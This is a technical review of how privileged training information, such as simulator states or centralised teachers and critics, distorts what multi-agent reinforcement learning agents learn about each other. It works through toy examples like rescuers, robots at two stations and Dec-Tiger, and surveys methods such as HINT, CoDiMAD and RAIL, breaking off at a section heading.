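# How privileged training information distorts what agents learn about other agents

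## What agents see in training and what they see in use

A football simulator stores the exact position and velocity of the ball and every player, but a humanoid robot has a camera on its head, and the ball regularly drops out of view while the robot dribbles. In *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning*, Maiorana, Spagnoli and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated humanoid to dribble past an opponent. In the first phase of training, a small network received the true state of the ball and the nearest opponent. In use, the robot had to estimate both from a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in the picture.

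Privileged information is available to the learning process during training but not to the agent in use. Robots, game-playing programs, driving systems and language models all learn with some form of it, and it often helps. But an agent that learns among other agents also acquires an other-agent model, which is whatever it uses to predict what another agent sees, wants or will do, whether explicit or implicit in its network. If the agent formed this model using privileged information, the model may still work with what the agent can observe in use, such as a camera picture. It may also fail, and in the worst case it makes wrong predictions with full confidence.

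*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model agents, traces the definition to work by Vapnik and Vashist in 2009. In their version, according to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the extra information served only to identify the difficult training examples and never entered the final decision. Developers now use it much more freely. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) lists examples that include extra camera views, simulator states, expert policies and the output of large pretrained models. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) add access to what other agents observe and do, which is the kind that matters most when there are several agents.

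### States, histories and beliefs

The state, s, is the full situation, including everything hidden from some agents, such as an opponent behind the robot on the pitch. A local observation is what one agent perceives at a given moment. An agent's history, h, is the sequence of its own past observations and actions, and a policy, π(a|h), is a rule that assigns a probability to each action given a history. After each step the agent receives a numerical reward, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Since the agent never receives s, the best it can do is hold a belief, b(s|h), which is the probability distribution over states given its history. If the robot saw the ball roll left a moment ago and now sees only grass, its belief should give most of the probability to states where the ball is on the left.

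Several such agents in one world make a partially observable stochastic game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as a tuple:

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

N is the set of agents, S is the set of states, and Aᵢ and Oᵢ are the actions and observations available to agent i. The distribution b₀ gives the probability of each starting state. All agents act at once at every step. T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after the joint action a, Z(o|s′, a) is the probability that the agents jointly receive the observations o, and Rᵢ is agent i's reward. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Each agent chooses its actions using only its own history. If all agents share one reward (Rᵢ = R), the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, the standard model of teamwork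 between agents that don't share their observations.

Garrido-Merchán's smallest example has two rescuers and two doors. A victim is behind one door, left or right with equal probability, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner that sees both signals averages 6.0. With a penalty of −2, two rescuers who each follow their own signal average 5.36. With a penalty of −20, the same behaviour averages −0.4, and the best they can do is agree on a door beforehand, ignore their signals and average 0. The pair's loss from not seeing each other's signals depends on the penalty for splitting up, even when the signals are equally accurate, so the planner's score is a poor guide to what agents can achieve with only their own information.

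The one-step problem with two doors is easy to work out by hand. Longer tasks are much harder, which is the main reason developers use privileged information. By a rough count in Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 2³², about four billion, deterministic policies over five steps. A sixth step squares that number. If the agent can see the full state, its policy needs only one action per state, and well-tested algorithms find good policies quickly. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) describe the appeal as separating "learning to see" from "learning to act", but they also warn of well-documented failures. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports one such failure in language models, where the scores of reasoning models fell by up to 17% in relative terms when they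 learned from a model that had privileged information.

### Reading another agent's actions

An agent acting alone needs only a belief over states to summarize its past, because everything it could know about the state came through its own history. Garrido-Merchán explains that this belief is no longer enough when there is a second agent. To predict what happens next, agent 1 must predict what agent 2 will do, but agent 2 acts on its own history, h₂, which agent 1 has never seen. Agent 1 therefore needs a joint belief over the state and h₂. Agent 2 needs the same about agent 1, which leads to an infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs.

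*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) gives an example of one agent estimating what another believes. A tiger sits behind one of two doors. Each of two agents can open a door or listen, and a listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Agent 1 listens, hears a growl on the left, and now believes there is an 85% chance that the tiger is behind the left door. It also knows that agent 2 started with no information and so must have listened too, which has moved agent 2's estimate for the left door to either 85% or 15%. Agent 1 should therefore assign a probability of about 75% to agent 2 also favoring the left door. This estimate matters because the tiger's location changes at random once either agent opens a door, and earlier growls then no longer help locate it.

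Actions carry information too. Suppose agent 1 watches agent 2 act, and let x stand for one possible course of play so far, with all its states and both histories in it. In the form that Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, use, Bayes' rule revises agent 1's belief to

b′(x) = b(x) · π₂(a₂ | h₂) · P(o₁ | x, a₂) / C

where a₂ is the action agent 1 saw, o₁ is whatever else it observed, and h₂ is the history agent 2 would have if x were true. C is the same product summed over every possible x, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor P(o₁ | x, a₂) is physics in a broad sense: the rules of the game, the motion of bodies, the noise of sensors. The factor π₂ is agent 2's policy, and no amount of physics supplies it.

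A variant of the rescuer example shows how much that factor can change a belief. Rescuer 2 now goes first while rescuer 1 watches. Rescuer 1 has a signal for the left door, so its belief in "left" is 80%, and it sees rescuer 2 enter on the left. If rescuer 2 follows its signal, the belief should rise to 94%. If rescuer 2 always goes left, whatever its signal, the belief should stay at 80%. If rescuer 2 does the opposite of its signal, the belief should fall to 50%. Even if rescuer 1 knows the accuracy of every sensor exactly, it can arrive at 94% when 50% is right, only because it assumes the wrong policy for its partner.

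Muglich and colleagues point out that the update assumes agent 1 already knows agent 2's policy, π₂, and that in a large game the sum over every possible course of play would take far too long to compute. Many agents therefore use a recurrent network, which compresses the history into a running summary. They learn whatever they know about π₂ during training, so it matters a good deal how training supplies that knowledge.

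### Where privileged information enters

Teams of agents are usually built with centralised training and decentralised execution, where training uses all agents' information to produce policies that each run on local observations. Amato traces this approach to planning research on Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to 1950s theories of team decisions, and knows of no formal definition of it. Training can use any information, including the true state, the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of future reward. The only firm condition is that each agent must be able to act using only its own history once training ends.

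Privileged information can be an input to a teacher policy, which a student policy learns to copy from local observations. Only the student is used after training, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) emphasizes that the student must pass the final evaluation. The student can learn what the teacher knows only as far as it can recover that knowledge from its own history. When it can't tell certain states apart, it learns an average of what the teacher would do in them, and the resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

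A critic is a network that estimates future reward during training, so that the policy can learn which of its actions turned out better than expected. The critic may take the full state as input while the policy receives only local observations. Developers discard the critic after training and keep the policy, which never received the hidden data as input. But the critic's influence on the policy remains, and a critic whose only input is the state can bias the policy.

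Privileged data can also be the target that a predictor learns to reconstruct, as in the football case. Maiorana and colleagues first trained a dribbling policy whose input included a code of 64 numbers, which one network compressed from the true ball and opponent states. They then froze the policy and trained a second network to produce the same code from a sequence of depth images, penalising the squared difference between the two codes. In use, the agent has only the depth images, the second network and the policy. The policy still uses the code as it did in training, so whatever the camera misses becomes an error in the code.

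Privileged information is least visible when it reaches an agent through its training partners. An agent that never receives a privileged input can still learn from partners that did. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on conversations in which a single model had written both speakers while seeing both private goals. Agents that train only with each other are a milder case, since each adapts to the others' policies throughout training. An agent keeps the habits that suited its training partners when it goes into use without them.

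### How a model of others goes wrong in use

The simplest failure occurs when an agent loses access to an input it relied on in training. In Maiorana and colleagues' simulations, the robot reached its target in all 50 trials on an empty pitch, in 96% of trials with one stationary obstacle, and in 46% when the obstacle chased the ball at up to 0.4 metres per second. It fell over in 52% of the trials with the moving obstacle. The camera doesn't explain the whole drop, because a moving opponent is harder to get round even for a robot that knows the opponent's exact position. The policy is the same network in both phases, so running the same trials with the true code instead of the reconstructed one would show how much of the drop comes from losing the privileged input.

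A model can also have every input it needs and still be accurate only for the partners it trained with. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each send one of two symbols and score 1 if the symbols match. One training run settles on always sending 0, another on always sending 1. Both runs score a perfect 1 in self-play, where agents trained together play together. In cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, the score is 0. Each run has learned a convention, an arbitrary shared meaning for an action that only agents trained together understand, and neither run's own score reveals it. The same gap appears in Hanabi, a much harder cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Muglich and colleagues measured 23.97 in self-play and 6.26 in cross-play for a set of agents that had all learned by the same method. In terms of the Bayes update, such agents can have the physics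 right and still apply the wrong π₂.

A correlation is more deceptive when the hidden information itself created it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A learner that trains on records of the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on what the expert knew, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But when the learner has to choose for itself, it does not know which box is right and picks one at random, and it still predicts the prize with certainty when the true chance is one half. More records of the same kind would not help, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

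Ortega and colleagues mention another such expert, a card player who can see the opponents' hands. Here the student's mistake is about other agents. The player would bet high when the opponents hold weak cards. A student that copies the bets without seeing the hands may take its own high bet as evidence that the opponents are weak, and bet higher still on the next round.

Ortega and colleagues derive a remedy in which the agent treats its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the past, and learns only from their effects. For the two boxes this gives the correct probability of one half, but it requires knowing which variables cause which. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) trains a separate model to estimate the hidden variable, and the imitator keeps using that model after training. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive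 Models* (2024), further training on the correct distribution, with the agent acting for itself, also removes the false inference. Little of this training is needed because the agent has already learned the structure of the task from the expert's records.

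## Copying a teacher who sees the whole team

Even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, a student that copies a privileged teacher learns only an average of what the teacher would do. When several students copy one teacher, each learns its own average separately.

### What a perfect copy does

Write π_T(a|s) for the teacher's policy and π(a|h) for the student's. The usual training loss is −log π(a|h), averaged over the actions the teacher took, so it is small when the student gave a high probability to what the teacher did. Now take all the moments in the data at which the student has the same history h. The state varies between them, and each state s makes up a share b(s|h). In each state the teacher picks action a with probability π_T(a|s), so the average loss at history h is

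L(h) = −Σₐ [Σₛ b(s|h) π_T(a|s)] log π(a|h)

The square bracket is the frequency of action a in the data at that history. A loss of this form is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies:

π(a|h) = Σₛ b(s|h) π_T(a|s)

A perfect student therefore takes each action with the teacher's probability of taking it, averaged over the student's belief about the state. If the teacher turns left in states that the student considers 70% likely together, and right in the rest, the student turns left 70% of the time. For a steering angle or a speed, developers often minimise the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions instead, so the student outputs the mean of the teacher's actions. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left in half the states and on the right in the other half, the student drives straight into it.

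Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, credit the 2021 work on ADVISOR and A2D with describing the imitation gap through this average. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the ADVISOR paper, proposed the gap as one explanation for why copying "more intelligent" teachers can lead to worse policies. ADVISOR shifts weight from copying to ordinary reinforcement learning wherever the student can't follow the teacher. According to Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, A2D instead exposes the teacher during training to the situations the student gets into.

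*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses two small problems to show how the averaging reduces the student's reward. In the first, one of two doors is correct, with equal probability, and only the teacher knows which. Choosing correctly earns 2 when the correct door is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The student learns to pick at random and earns 0.75 on average, though it would average 1 by always going left. The imitation loss doesn't include rewards, so it treats missing the 2 and missing the 1 as equally bad. In the second problem, the correct door always earns 1, and the student can give up 0.1 to find out which door that is, leaving it with 0.9. But the teacher already knows, so its data contain no examples of giving up the 0.1, and the student guesses and averages 0.5.

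### Two robots and two stations

With a second agent, copying can fail even when all actions are equally good given what each student can observe. Suppose robots A and B score 1 if one goes to the left station and the other to the right, and 0 otherwise. A fair coin that only the teacher sees decides which robot goes left. The teacher always scores 1. Without seeing the coin, each student learns to go left half the time, as the formula predicts. The students choose independently, so they end up at different stations half the time and score 0.5 on average.

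A and B could solve the problem without any information about the coin by following a convention in which A always goes left and B always goes right. But this convention matches the teacher poorly, as measured by the imitation loss.

| What the students do | Imitation loss per robot | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Each goes left or right with equal probability | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A goes left and B goes right, each 99% of the time | 2.31 | 0.98 |
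| A always goes left and B always goes right | infinite | 1.00 |

The last loss is infinite because the teacher sends A to the right half the time, and the convention gives that action zero probability. If a pair of robots had the nearly perfect policy in the second row, further training on the teacher's data would push them back towards 50/50.

If p is the probability that A goes left and q the probability that B goes right, the team scores pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) on average. This equals 1 only if p and q are both 1 or both 0, so students that choose independently can coordinate perfectly only if neither chooses at random.

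The coin flip can also come from the teacher instead of the world. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes three agents that each name a whole number and succeed if the numbers add up to 10. All of them see the full state. Their teacher chooses the numbers in turn: the first agent names 3 or 4 at random, the second always names 3, and the third, having seen both numbers, names whatever brings the total to 10. The teacher therefore always succeeds, but students that copy the three agents separately succeed only half the time, because the third student doesn't know what the first one picked. If the teacher had always played 4, 3, 3, the students could have copied it exactly.

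In some methods, the students copy the teacher's estimates of future reward instead of its actions. In *CTDS* (2022), an early method with one centralised teacher and many students, each student learns to use its partial observations to approximate the value the teacher gave to each of that student's actions. Copying values helps with the two doors of unequal worth. Averaged over the student's belief, the left door is worth 1 and the right door 0.5, so a student that picks the door with the higher value chooses correctly. Copying values doesn't help with the stations, where left and right have the same average value for each robot.

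### When a robot's own move looks like news about its partner

The teacher's data contain a second trap. In every recorded episode, "I go left" implies "my partner goes right". Suppose robot A also learns to predict B, or simply carries its own last move in its history, as a recurrent network does. After going left, it can apply Bayes' rule to the coin. Call the outcome that sends A left "heads". The teacher goes left with probability 1 on heads and 0 on tails, so

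b(heads | left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

A is now certain that the coin came up heads and that B is on the right, which is correct in the teacher's episodes. In use, however, A had a ½ probability of going left whichever way the coin fell. Both factors in the formula are then ½ and cancel, so A's belief should stay at ½. Instead, A is certain of B's position and wrong half the time, and if both robots are at the left station, neither has any reason to check.

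Robot A treats its own action as evidence, like the learner in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog, but here the resulting mistake is about what another agent is doing.

Letting the students act during data collection removes the false certainty. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), a standard method, the student acts and the teacher only labels each situation with the action it would have taken. The moves in the student's history are then its own, so it correctly learns that they carry no information about the coin. But the labels still depend on the coin. When both robots have gone left, the teacher tells one to stay and the other to move, so each student averages over the two labels and learns to do either with equal probability.

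### HINT: a teacher that learns from its students' mistakes

Cho, Altundas and Gombolay (2026) tested copying on teams of up to ten agents in *Interactive Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Teachers in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In an earlier version, *Interactive Distillation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they give three reasons why centralised teachers fail. A good teacher is hard to train when many agents have to act together. Students reach situations that the teacher never met in training, where its advice is poor. The teacher also sees things that the students don't. Cho and colleagues found that the states visited by teachers and students differed more as maps and teams grew.

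The experiments used two simulated tasks. In FireCommander, a wildfire spreads over a grid. Some agents can see the fire but can't put it out, and others can put it out but can't see it. In MARINE, ships must reach their destinations before they run out of fuel, and supply vessels must meet them at sea to refuel them in changing weather. The hard versions have six agents of one kind and four of the other.

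The HINT method starts with a two-layer teacher. A coordinator sees all agents' observations and gives each agent a subgoal, and a lower layer chooses each agent's actions from that subgoal and the agent's own observation. To prepare the teacher for its students' mistakes, HINT lets the students play up to a random moment, has the teacher finish the episode, and trains the teacher on the whole episode. The students learn through a filtered form of DAgger. In each situation they reach, the teacher proposes an action, and a simulation continues from there with the teacher in control. The proposed action enters the training data only if the simulated episode succeeds.

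The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs except for the teacher's. "Other methods" means the best of six alternatives that trained without a teacher.

| | MARINE, medium | MARINE, hard | FireCommander, medium | FireCommander, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with all observations | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| HINT students | 98.7 | 53.3 | 84.0 | 51.3 |
| Other methods | 98.7 | 0.7 | 82.0 | 19.3 |
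| Other methods, after first copying HINT's teacher | – | 38.0 | – | 42.7 |

Cho and colleagues summarise the gains in success rate as 60% to 165%, which are relative gains on the hard tasks. The 165% is the rise from 19.3 to 51.3 in FireCommander, and the 60% is HINT's lead in MARINE over PTDE, another method in which students learn from a privileged teacher. The last row is a fairer comparison because those agents also had the teacher's help. Against them, HINT's lead shrinks to about 40% in MARINE and 20% in FireCommander. The FireCommander runs in that row varied so much (a standard deviation of 38 points) that three runs are too few to show whether the lead is real. On the medium tasks, HINT has almost no lead.

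HINT clearly addresses the first two of its three problems. Teachers without the two layers succeeded in none of the hard MARINE episodes and in fewer than 10% of the hard FireCommander ones, even with three times the training. Removing either the shared episodes or the filter lowered the students' success on the hard tasks. The case that HINT addresses the third problem is weaker. Cho and colleagues say the filter removes advice that depends on observations the students lack, but the simulation tests whether the teacher can finish the job from there using everything the teacher sees. In the two-station problem, "go left" and "go right" would both pass the filter, since the teacher succeeds with either, and the students would be back at 50/50.

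HINT's students also send each other messages when deployed, which the two station robots can't do. Without messages, success fell from 84% to zero in medium FireCommander and from 98.7% to 92.7% in medium MARINE. The large drop in FireCommander makes sense because a firefighting agent that can't see fire has to hear about it from another agent. Messages supply part of what the teacher knew, so the students have less to average over. Even with messages, the students' success rate on the hard tasks is about 45 percentage points below the teacher's.

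### Richer students that still choose alone

*CoDiMAD* (Tao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the averaging directly, for teams of robots that can't communicate. The teacher sees the whole arena, including every teammate and target. Each student has a laser scanner and sees teammates and targets only within a limited range. The paper writes the distribution of the teacher's actions, given what one robot observes, as an integral over the hidden states, which is the averaging formula again. It shows that this distribution has several separate peaks when different hidden states require clearly different actions. A student trained on squared error outputs the mean, which may lie between the peaks and be useless.

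Their students use a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. Training adds random noise to the teacher's recorded actions, and a network learns to predict that noise. To choose an action, the robot starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps. Different starting noise can lead to different peaks, so the robot picks one of the teacher's actions instead of averaging them. On three cooperative tasks, these students outperformed both students that copied the mean and robots that learned from their local observations without a teacher.

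At the two stations, robots that copy the mean would both stop between the stations and score 0. Perfect diffusion students would reproduce the teacher's 50/50 split exactly and score 0.5. The other half of the score requires the two robots' choices to be linked, and nothing in the training can link them. Each entry in Tao and colleagues' data pairs one robot's observation with that robot's action, and training never compares the action with what a teammate did at the same moment. In use, each robot draws its own noise, so the draws are independent however rich the distribution each student samples from.

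Diffusion students can still coordinate better if they can watch each other. When a robot sets off firmly to the left, any teammate in range can see where it is heading and choose its next action accordingly, which it couldn't do if the robot hovered between two options. This may well explain part of the improvement in CoDiMAD, whose robots move continuously and see their neighbours. But the robots need time to adjust, and they need training data that show how to recover from a clash. Tao and colleagues kept only episodes in which the teacher succeeded without a collision.

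Robots could also be given a shared list of random numbers before the mission, which they could use to coordinate their random choices. They would have to learn to use the list in matching ways, so the training would have to treat them as a pair. *MIMIC-D* (2025) trains its diffusion policies together on expert demonstrations and runs them on local information, but the same limit applies whenever two robots have to commit to a choice at the same moment without a common signal.

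*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) takes a step towards changing the teacher. Its teacher turns one joint draw of noise into one joint action, and each student learns to reproduce its own part of that action from its own observation and its own part of the noise. A critic's estimates of future reward also guide the copying. The students again act independently, so any improvement has to come from what each of them learns to do, for example from favouring one arrangement over another. Adopting such a convention requires the copied distribution to change.

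### Teachers that stay within a student's reach

Students can't copy a teacher that follows the coin, but they could copy one that ignores it. Messikommer and colleagues train teacher and student together, and the teacher pays for being hard to copy. It maximises the average of

r(s, a) − λ · KL(π_T(·|s), π_S(·|h))

where π_S is the student's policy, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two action distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training also pulls the teacher's network directly towards the student's actions. Rendering a camera picture for the student at every step would be slow, so another network learns to guess the student's action from the teacher's input.

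The two-station problem shows why this can work for a team. While the students are at 50/50, every teacher with a fixed plan gets the same penalty. The students then learn whatever the teacher does consistently. If the teacher follows the coin, the penalty stays at 0.69 per robot. If it always sends A to the left, the penalty falls to zero and the team still scores 1, so the teacher gets a higher reward by ignoring the coin.

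Messikommer and colleagues motivate the penalty with a known bound on the student's shortfall, 2√2 · r_max/(1 − γ)² · √ε, where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε the largest average divergence. With γ = 0.99, the factor before √ε is about 28,000 times r_max, but no policy can earn more than 100 times r_max in total. The guarantee is therefore very loose, and the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

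In the first, an agent must reach a goal on the far side of a maze with lava in it. The teacher can tell lava from safe path and the student can't. An ordinary teacher walked through the maze, and students that copied it failed. With the penalty, the teacher went round the outside, and the student reached the goal in every test run. In the second, a simulated quadrotor must avoid four pillars. The teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, whether or not they took the student into account. Students succeeded in 5% of runs when they copied recorded flights, in 8% with DAgger and in 46% with the full method, whose teacher had learned to point the camera where it was flying. Most of that gain came from the teacher and student sharing the last layer of their networks, which learned from the teacher's much larger experience. A version that kept the shared layer but dropped the penalty and the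 direct pull reached 38%.

The third task was to open a drawer with a robot arm that can block its own camera, and the teacher learned to keep the handle in view. The method succeeded much more often than DAgger, but the published success rates conflict. The text reports 77% for the method and 47% for DAgger, while the results table reports 88% and 34%.

Guided policy optimisation, from the paper with the two doors, keeps the teacher close to the student by resetting it. In each round, the teacher collects data by acting, reinforcement learning improves the teacher, the student copies the improved teacher, and the teacher's policy is reset to the student's. If the left door is worth 2, the right door is worth 1, and both policies start at 50/50, a small improvement might raise the teacher's probability of going left to 60% when left is correct, but lower it only to 45% when right is correct,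 because the reward there is smaller. The student copies the average, about 52%. The teacher restarts from there in both states, and over many rounds the student approaches the best policy, which is always to go left. The student still averages the teacher's behaviour across the two states, but each round now averages small steps whose size depends on the reward.

Li and colleagues prove that under a standard form of the teacher's update, the student's progress is equivalent to direct reinforcement learning restricted to the policies the student can carry out. In practice they let the teacher stay slightly ahead instead of resetting it completely. On simulated walking and swimming robots with noisy sensors and no velocity readings, the full versions of guided policy optimisation did better than direct reinforcement learning, whether or not the latter used a critic that sees the state. Methods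 that copied a finished teacher did well on only two of the robots and got worse quickly as the noise increased. Guided policy optimisation failed on a hard memory task, where the student's network couldn't retain what it had seen and the teacher moved too far ahead.

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) restricts what the teacher can use. The student can match the teacher exactly if the teacher's action, given what the student observes, doesn't depend on anything else the teacher observes. *RAIL* tries to enforce this with two encoders, networks that compress the teacher's and the student's observations into short codes. Training makes the two codes match when they come from the same moment and differ when they come from different moments, so information that only the teacher has tends to drop out. A single policy learns to act from the teacher's code and then runs on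 the student's.

One of their tasks hides the goal in one of four corners and tells only the teacher which. Students that copied an ordinary teacher from recordings found the goal in 24% of episodes, and students trained with DAgger found it in 38%. Messikommer and colleagues' method reached 37%, and RAIL reached 100%. A network trained to predict the corner from RAIL's code was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing (25%), though it could predict the agent's own position perfectly. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward signal change the encoders too, information about the hidden corner evidently leaked back into the code, and success fell to 28%. They offer no formal guarantee, and plain reinforcement learning without a teacher also reached 100% on this task. RAIL does better than plain reinforcement learning in tasks with richer observations, such as one in which the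 agent collects health items, where RAIL reached 98% and plain reinforcement learning 78%.

Designers can also choose by hand what the teacher is allowed to know, as some have done for driving experts. Meher and colleagues compared two such teachers for a robot that searches a building for objects, such as all the chairs. One knew where every object was, while the other had to search because it didn't know what was in rooms it hadn't entered. The fully informed teacher collected more objects itself but never demonstrated how to search. Its student found 65.5% of the objects within 2,000 steps, compared with 72.7% for the searching teacher's student.

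### Which of these tests include other agents

None of these experiments involves a second agent. The quadrotor flies among fixed pillars, and the maze, drawer, walking, corner and building tasks each have a single agent. Messikommer and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to several agents, and Li and colleagues name this as future work. The existing experiments measure how well a student performs when facts about the world are hidden from it, so they are evidence about averaging over states. They don't test whether the teacher's plan still works when each agent carries out its part alone.

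Extending RAIL, for example, raises the question of whose information the teacher should use, since the information it has in common with robot A differs from what it has in common with robot B. If each robot's actions may depend only on what that robot can see, a teacher that directs both robots at once loses most of its advantage. The opposite extreme is a pursuit teacher that knows where its opponent will go, which a later section discusses.

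Of the methods that change the teacher's plan to suit the students, *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* tests the idea most directly on teams. The teacher chooses the agents' actions in turn, knowing the previous choices. The students learn to act separately, and the teacher is then reset to what they can do. Li and colleagues prove that this improves the students from round to round in a simplified setting where everyone sees the full state. In tests on 43 tasks, the method consistently beat strong methods with centralised critics and matched or surpassed fully centralised control. In the two-station example, robots choosing between the stations at exactly 50/50 would make no progress with small updates, because the improved teacher would favour both arrangements equally. But any lean towards one arrangement makes that arrangement more rewarding, so the lean grows into a convention.

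### When copying provably works

Sometimes none of these remedies is necessary. Cai and colleagues first prove how badly copying can go, using a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. Here γ measures how much the observations reveal about the state, from 0 for nothing to 1 for the exact state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the copied policy can fall short of the best possible one by nearly (1 − γ)/4, even with infinite data. This holds no matter who collects the data or how the loss measures differences.

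The shortfall disappears at γ = 1, which points to Cai and colleagues' condition. Copying works if the agent's history always determines the state with certainty, even if no single observation does. It's enough that the agent can work out the new state from the previous state, its last action and its current observation, as in a world without chance whose starting state it can identify. The belief b(s|h) then puts all its weight on one state, so the sum in the averaging formula has only one term. Under this condition, they prove that a student can come as close as desired to its teacher, using data and computing time that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without privileged information, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps it takes to identify the state.

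With several agents, each one must be able to work out the state from its own information, including anything the others share with it. If only their combined observations reveal the state, even computing a stable joint plan (a coarse correlated equilibrium, from which no agent gains by opting out in advance) is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do it. The station robots don't meet the requirement, since neither can work out the coin. The agents whose numbers must add up to 10 do meet it, but copying the teacher separately still fails because the first agent's random choice is not part of the state. A team therefore also needs either a teacher whose joint plan its members can carry out separately or a shared source of randomness.

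Cai and colleagues' guarantee for games also requires each agent's way of working out the state to stay accurate when any one agent departs from the teacher's plan. Their algorithm therefore makes the agents take turns departing from it during training. Otherwise an agent could learn to infer the state from its partners' usual behaviour, and get it wrong when one of them did something else.

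## Critics that see the full state

Actor-critic methods let agents learn with privileged information without copying a teacher. The actor is the policy, and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. After each step, training compares the critic's estimates before and after the action:

δ = r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is the reward for that step and γ is the discount. A positive δ means the action turned out better than expected, and the update makes the actor more likely to choose it the next time it has the same history. A negative δ makes the action less likely. The critic learns from the same number, by adjusting its estimates to reduce δ². The actor never receives the critic's input, so if a privileged critic distorts what an agent learns about its partners, the distortion has to come through δ.

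Agents that learn together especially need a good critic because their partners keep changing. The same action in the same situation may earn 10 early in training and nothing later, for reasons that no single agent can observe. Two methods, MADDPG (2017) and COMA (2018), popularised critics that receive more information than any single agent. As Amato describes them, MADDPG's critic takes the actions and observations of all agents and can also take the state. MADDPG trains one critic per agent because it also covers competing agents, whose rewards differ. COMA trains a single critic for a cooperative team and gives it the full state. To estimate one agent's contribution, COMA starts with the value of the team's actions and subtracts the average value if that agent chose again while the others kept their actions.

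Neither method is widely used today, but critics with privileged input are. MAPPO, a popular successor that limits how far each update can change the policy, has one, and so does PerfectDou, a card-playing program described in the next section. The state is an attractive input because it is short and accurate, whereas a history grows with every step and the critic has to learn which parts of it matter. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) found that earlier papers reported almost only benefits from centralised critics, including better cooperation and lower variance. They then proved that several of these benefits don't exist in theory.

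### Listening for the tiger

Dec-Tiger is a cooperative version of the earlier problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening is again 85% accurate, but the game now ends when either agent opens a door. Lyu and colleagues use these rewards:

| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
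| One opens the safe door and the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door and the other listens | −101 |

Suppose both agents listen five times, and each then opens the door where it heard the tiger less often. Each agent picks the safe door 97% of the time, and opening the doors earns the team 13.7 on average. The five rounds of listening subtract 10, which leaves 3.7. If the agents opened a door immediately, their best plan would be to agree on one beforehand, which averages −15, so the team does much better by listening first.

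A critic that sees only the state gives listening no credit. The state in Dec-Tiger is the tiger's position, and listening doesn't move the tiger, so V(after) equals V(before) whatever the critic has learned. Without discounting, δ is −2 for every round of listening. For this pair of agents, the critic's estimate settles at 3.7, so the last step, opening the doors, gets an average δ of 13.7 − 3.7 = 10 and all the credit for the team's success.

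The effect on learning is clearest if the agents also have a "wait" action that carries no penalty and reveals nothing. If both agents wait in one of the five rounds and guess when their evidence is tied, they avoid a penalty of 2, but opening a door then earns only 6.0 on average, so their total reward falls by 5.7. The state-only critic gives waiting a δ of 0 and listening a δ of −2, so training pushes the agents towards waiting. Giving the critic the round number wouldn't help, because it would change both values by the same amount.

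### What this does to teamwork

When the agents listen five times, nearly all of the gap between 13.7 and a perfect 20 comes from the 5% of games in which they open different doors. They almost never both choose the tiger's door. By that point, an agent would gain more from knowing what its partner had heard than from listening again.

Suppose the agents could tell each other what they had heard, at a penalty of 1. The message wouldn't move the tiger either, so a state-only critic would give it a δ of −1. The same applies to any action whose only benefit is a change in what some agent knows, such as looking to see whether a partner has noticed an obstacle. The reward arrives later, and the critic credits it to whatever the agents are doing by then. An agent trained this way has little incentive to find out what its partners know or to tell them what it knows, so its model of them is worse.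 The exception is when the state records the change, for instance in a list of the messages sent.

### Averages that match and averages that don't

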